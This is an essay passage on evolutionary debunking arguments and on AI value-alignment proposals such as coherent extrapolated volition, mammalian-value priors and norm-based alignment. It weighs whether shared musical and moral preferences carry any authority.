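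According to evolutionary debunking arguments, people share some values because of natural selection, not because those values are correct. Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) is the best-known example. Ancestors who favoured their own children left more descendants, whether or not favouring them was right. If moral truths don't depend on what people think, selection could have led people to them only by a remarkable coincidence.

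This argument removes a reason for trusting a shared preference without showing that the preference is wrong. Evolution presumably explains why nearly everyone dislikes pain, and few people conclude from this that pain doesn't matter. The argument may also undermine more than intended, because evolution shaped the abilities people use to criticise their biases. Realists can point out that evolution also shaped the ability to count, and people built reliable mathematics on that ability. Much of the dispute is over whether people can correct their moral reasoning in the same way.

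The debunking argument also applies to preferences that evolution didn't cause. If everyone came to like fifths through radio and hymns, their agreement would be no better evidence that fifths are worth liking than if they had evolved to like them.

### AI proposals built on shared values

Several proposals for AI rely on shared values, but none simply adopts what most people prefer now. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that an advanced AI should act on what people would want under better conditions. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry of the same name describes an AI that predicts what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people they wish to be, and "had grown up farther together". The AI would then look for the desires that converge.

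An earlier version of the LessWrong Wiki entry *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and chooses box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. To give Fred what he wants, someone would have to go against his decision and hand him box B.

Extrapolation could deal with both kinds of counterexample, since people who knew more might drop their biases and agree about slavery. But the outcome depends on how the AI extrapolates. Tsimane' villagers who had grown up with Bostonians might well like fifths, and Bostonians who had grown up with *Sutartinės* singers might like seconds. "Growing up together" could produce agreement just as sharing a radio station does, without giving anyone a better view. Fred's case is easy because everyone knows what counts as finding the diamond.

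Sarma and Hay look for common ground in biology instead. They divide human values into three parts: those people share with other mammals, those that come from human cognition, and those produced by thousands of years of culture. For the first part, they use the seven emotional systems listed by the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and his co-author Lucy Biven: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. They suggest that an AI that started with this list could learn what people value from fewer examples and make fewer harmful mistakes while learning.

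This is a reasonable starting point for learning, and Sarma and Hay explicitly deny that mammalian values are the same as human values. A follow-up, *AI Safety and Reproducibility* (2017), acknowledges major controversies in the underlying science. The list may also be too general to predict particular preferences, since people agreed only weakly with other species about which animal calls sound better.

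The list of universal drives can't serve as a moral standard, because it includes rage. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) raises the possibility of identifying human drives and building only some of them into AI, leaving out aggression and the pursuit of power. That may be sensible, but it can't be justified on the grounds that those drives are less universal than care or play.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel instead looked for fair principles that people could endorse on reflection while still disagreeing about morality. He considered three ways of finding them. People with different worldviews might support the same principles, such as human rights, for their own reasons. They might ask what they would choose if they didn't know their own position in society. Or they might combine their views through voting or a similar procedure.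 On this approach, a principle has authority because people could accept it as fair, which is a stricter test than whether they like the same things.

### Preferences as evidence

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and argue that preferences should not be the target of alignment. They think people construct preferences from their values and reasons, so a preference is evidence of what matters to someone, but it can be misleading. They point out that raters who compare chatbot answers are usually applying a standard, judging which answer is more helpful or less harmful rather than which one they would enjoy.

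A majority can misapply such a standard. If most raters don't recognise antisemitic tropes, a system trained on their pooled ratings will miss those tropes too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the people an output is most likely to harm, partly because they tend to know more about the harm. In another of their examples, most users would enjoy a chatbot that generates copyrighted stories, but the copyright holders might deserve a veto.

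They propose that each AI system should follow norms suited to its role, negotiated by the people it affects. For instance, a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and an assistant should respect its user's choices without harming others. Because agreement may be impossible, they suggest that developers could use norms people would hypothetically agree to, or that each group could run its own system where that system hardly affects outsiders.

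The second reply works well for music, where disagreement does little harm. Under the first, someone has to decide what people would have agreed to, which is also a problem for extrapolated volition. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect people to agree on norms more easily than on a single scale for ranking every outcome. That seems right, but it doesn't help much when people dispute the norm itself.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) also criticises preference satisfaction as a goal. People have preferences at several levels, from passing wants to long-term commitments, and it isn't clear which level should have authority. Since a system can shape what people want, their satisfaction doesn't show that it respects their choices. This is a serious problem for the view that universality gives a preference authority, because a company could then make its own product legitimate by changing everyone's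 taste.

### From chords to morals

Findings about chords provide very little evidence about which moral values are correct. One difference between musical and moral preferences is that a mistake about music does little harm, whereas a mistake about medical consent could do lasting harm.

Moral judgements also depend on reasons more than taste does. When critics cite rules to prove that a poem is good, Kant writes, "I stop my ears". It is reasonable to ignore a lecture on why one should enjoy a tritone, but not an argument against slavery. Kant held that judgements about what is good rest on concepts, and so can claim everyone's agreement, which mere enjoyment can't.

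Moral preferences are also often about how to treat other people. Owning slaves takes away other people's freedom, unlike a taste for rough intervals, which leaves everyone else free to listen to something different. Hume tolerated differences in taste but refused to excuse the cruelty of Homer's heroes as a custom of their time. The boundary between taste and morality isn't perfectly sharp, however. Cova and colleagues cite studies in which people were willing to call judgements about highly disgusting things true or false, so people may sometimes mistake a strong dislike for a moral insight.

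In morals, as in music, a belief can look universal because researchers have asked too few kinds of people. Cova's first studies of beauty used 80 students in Paris, and critics rightly objected. But the philosophers whose assumption he was testing had often relied on their own sense of what everyone thinks. In a separate survey of philosophers, 41% called aesthetic value objective, and specialists in aesthetics were more likely to do so. Cova and colleagues suspect that these specialists mistook their own view for common sense.

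AI developers could also overestimate how widely a moral value is shared if their colleagues, their raters and the people who wrote their training text mostly come from similar backgrounds. To check, they would need to ask people who grew up with different norms about particular cases. If those people disagreed, the developers would know the value was less widely shared than they had thought, but they would still have to work out who was right.
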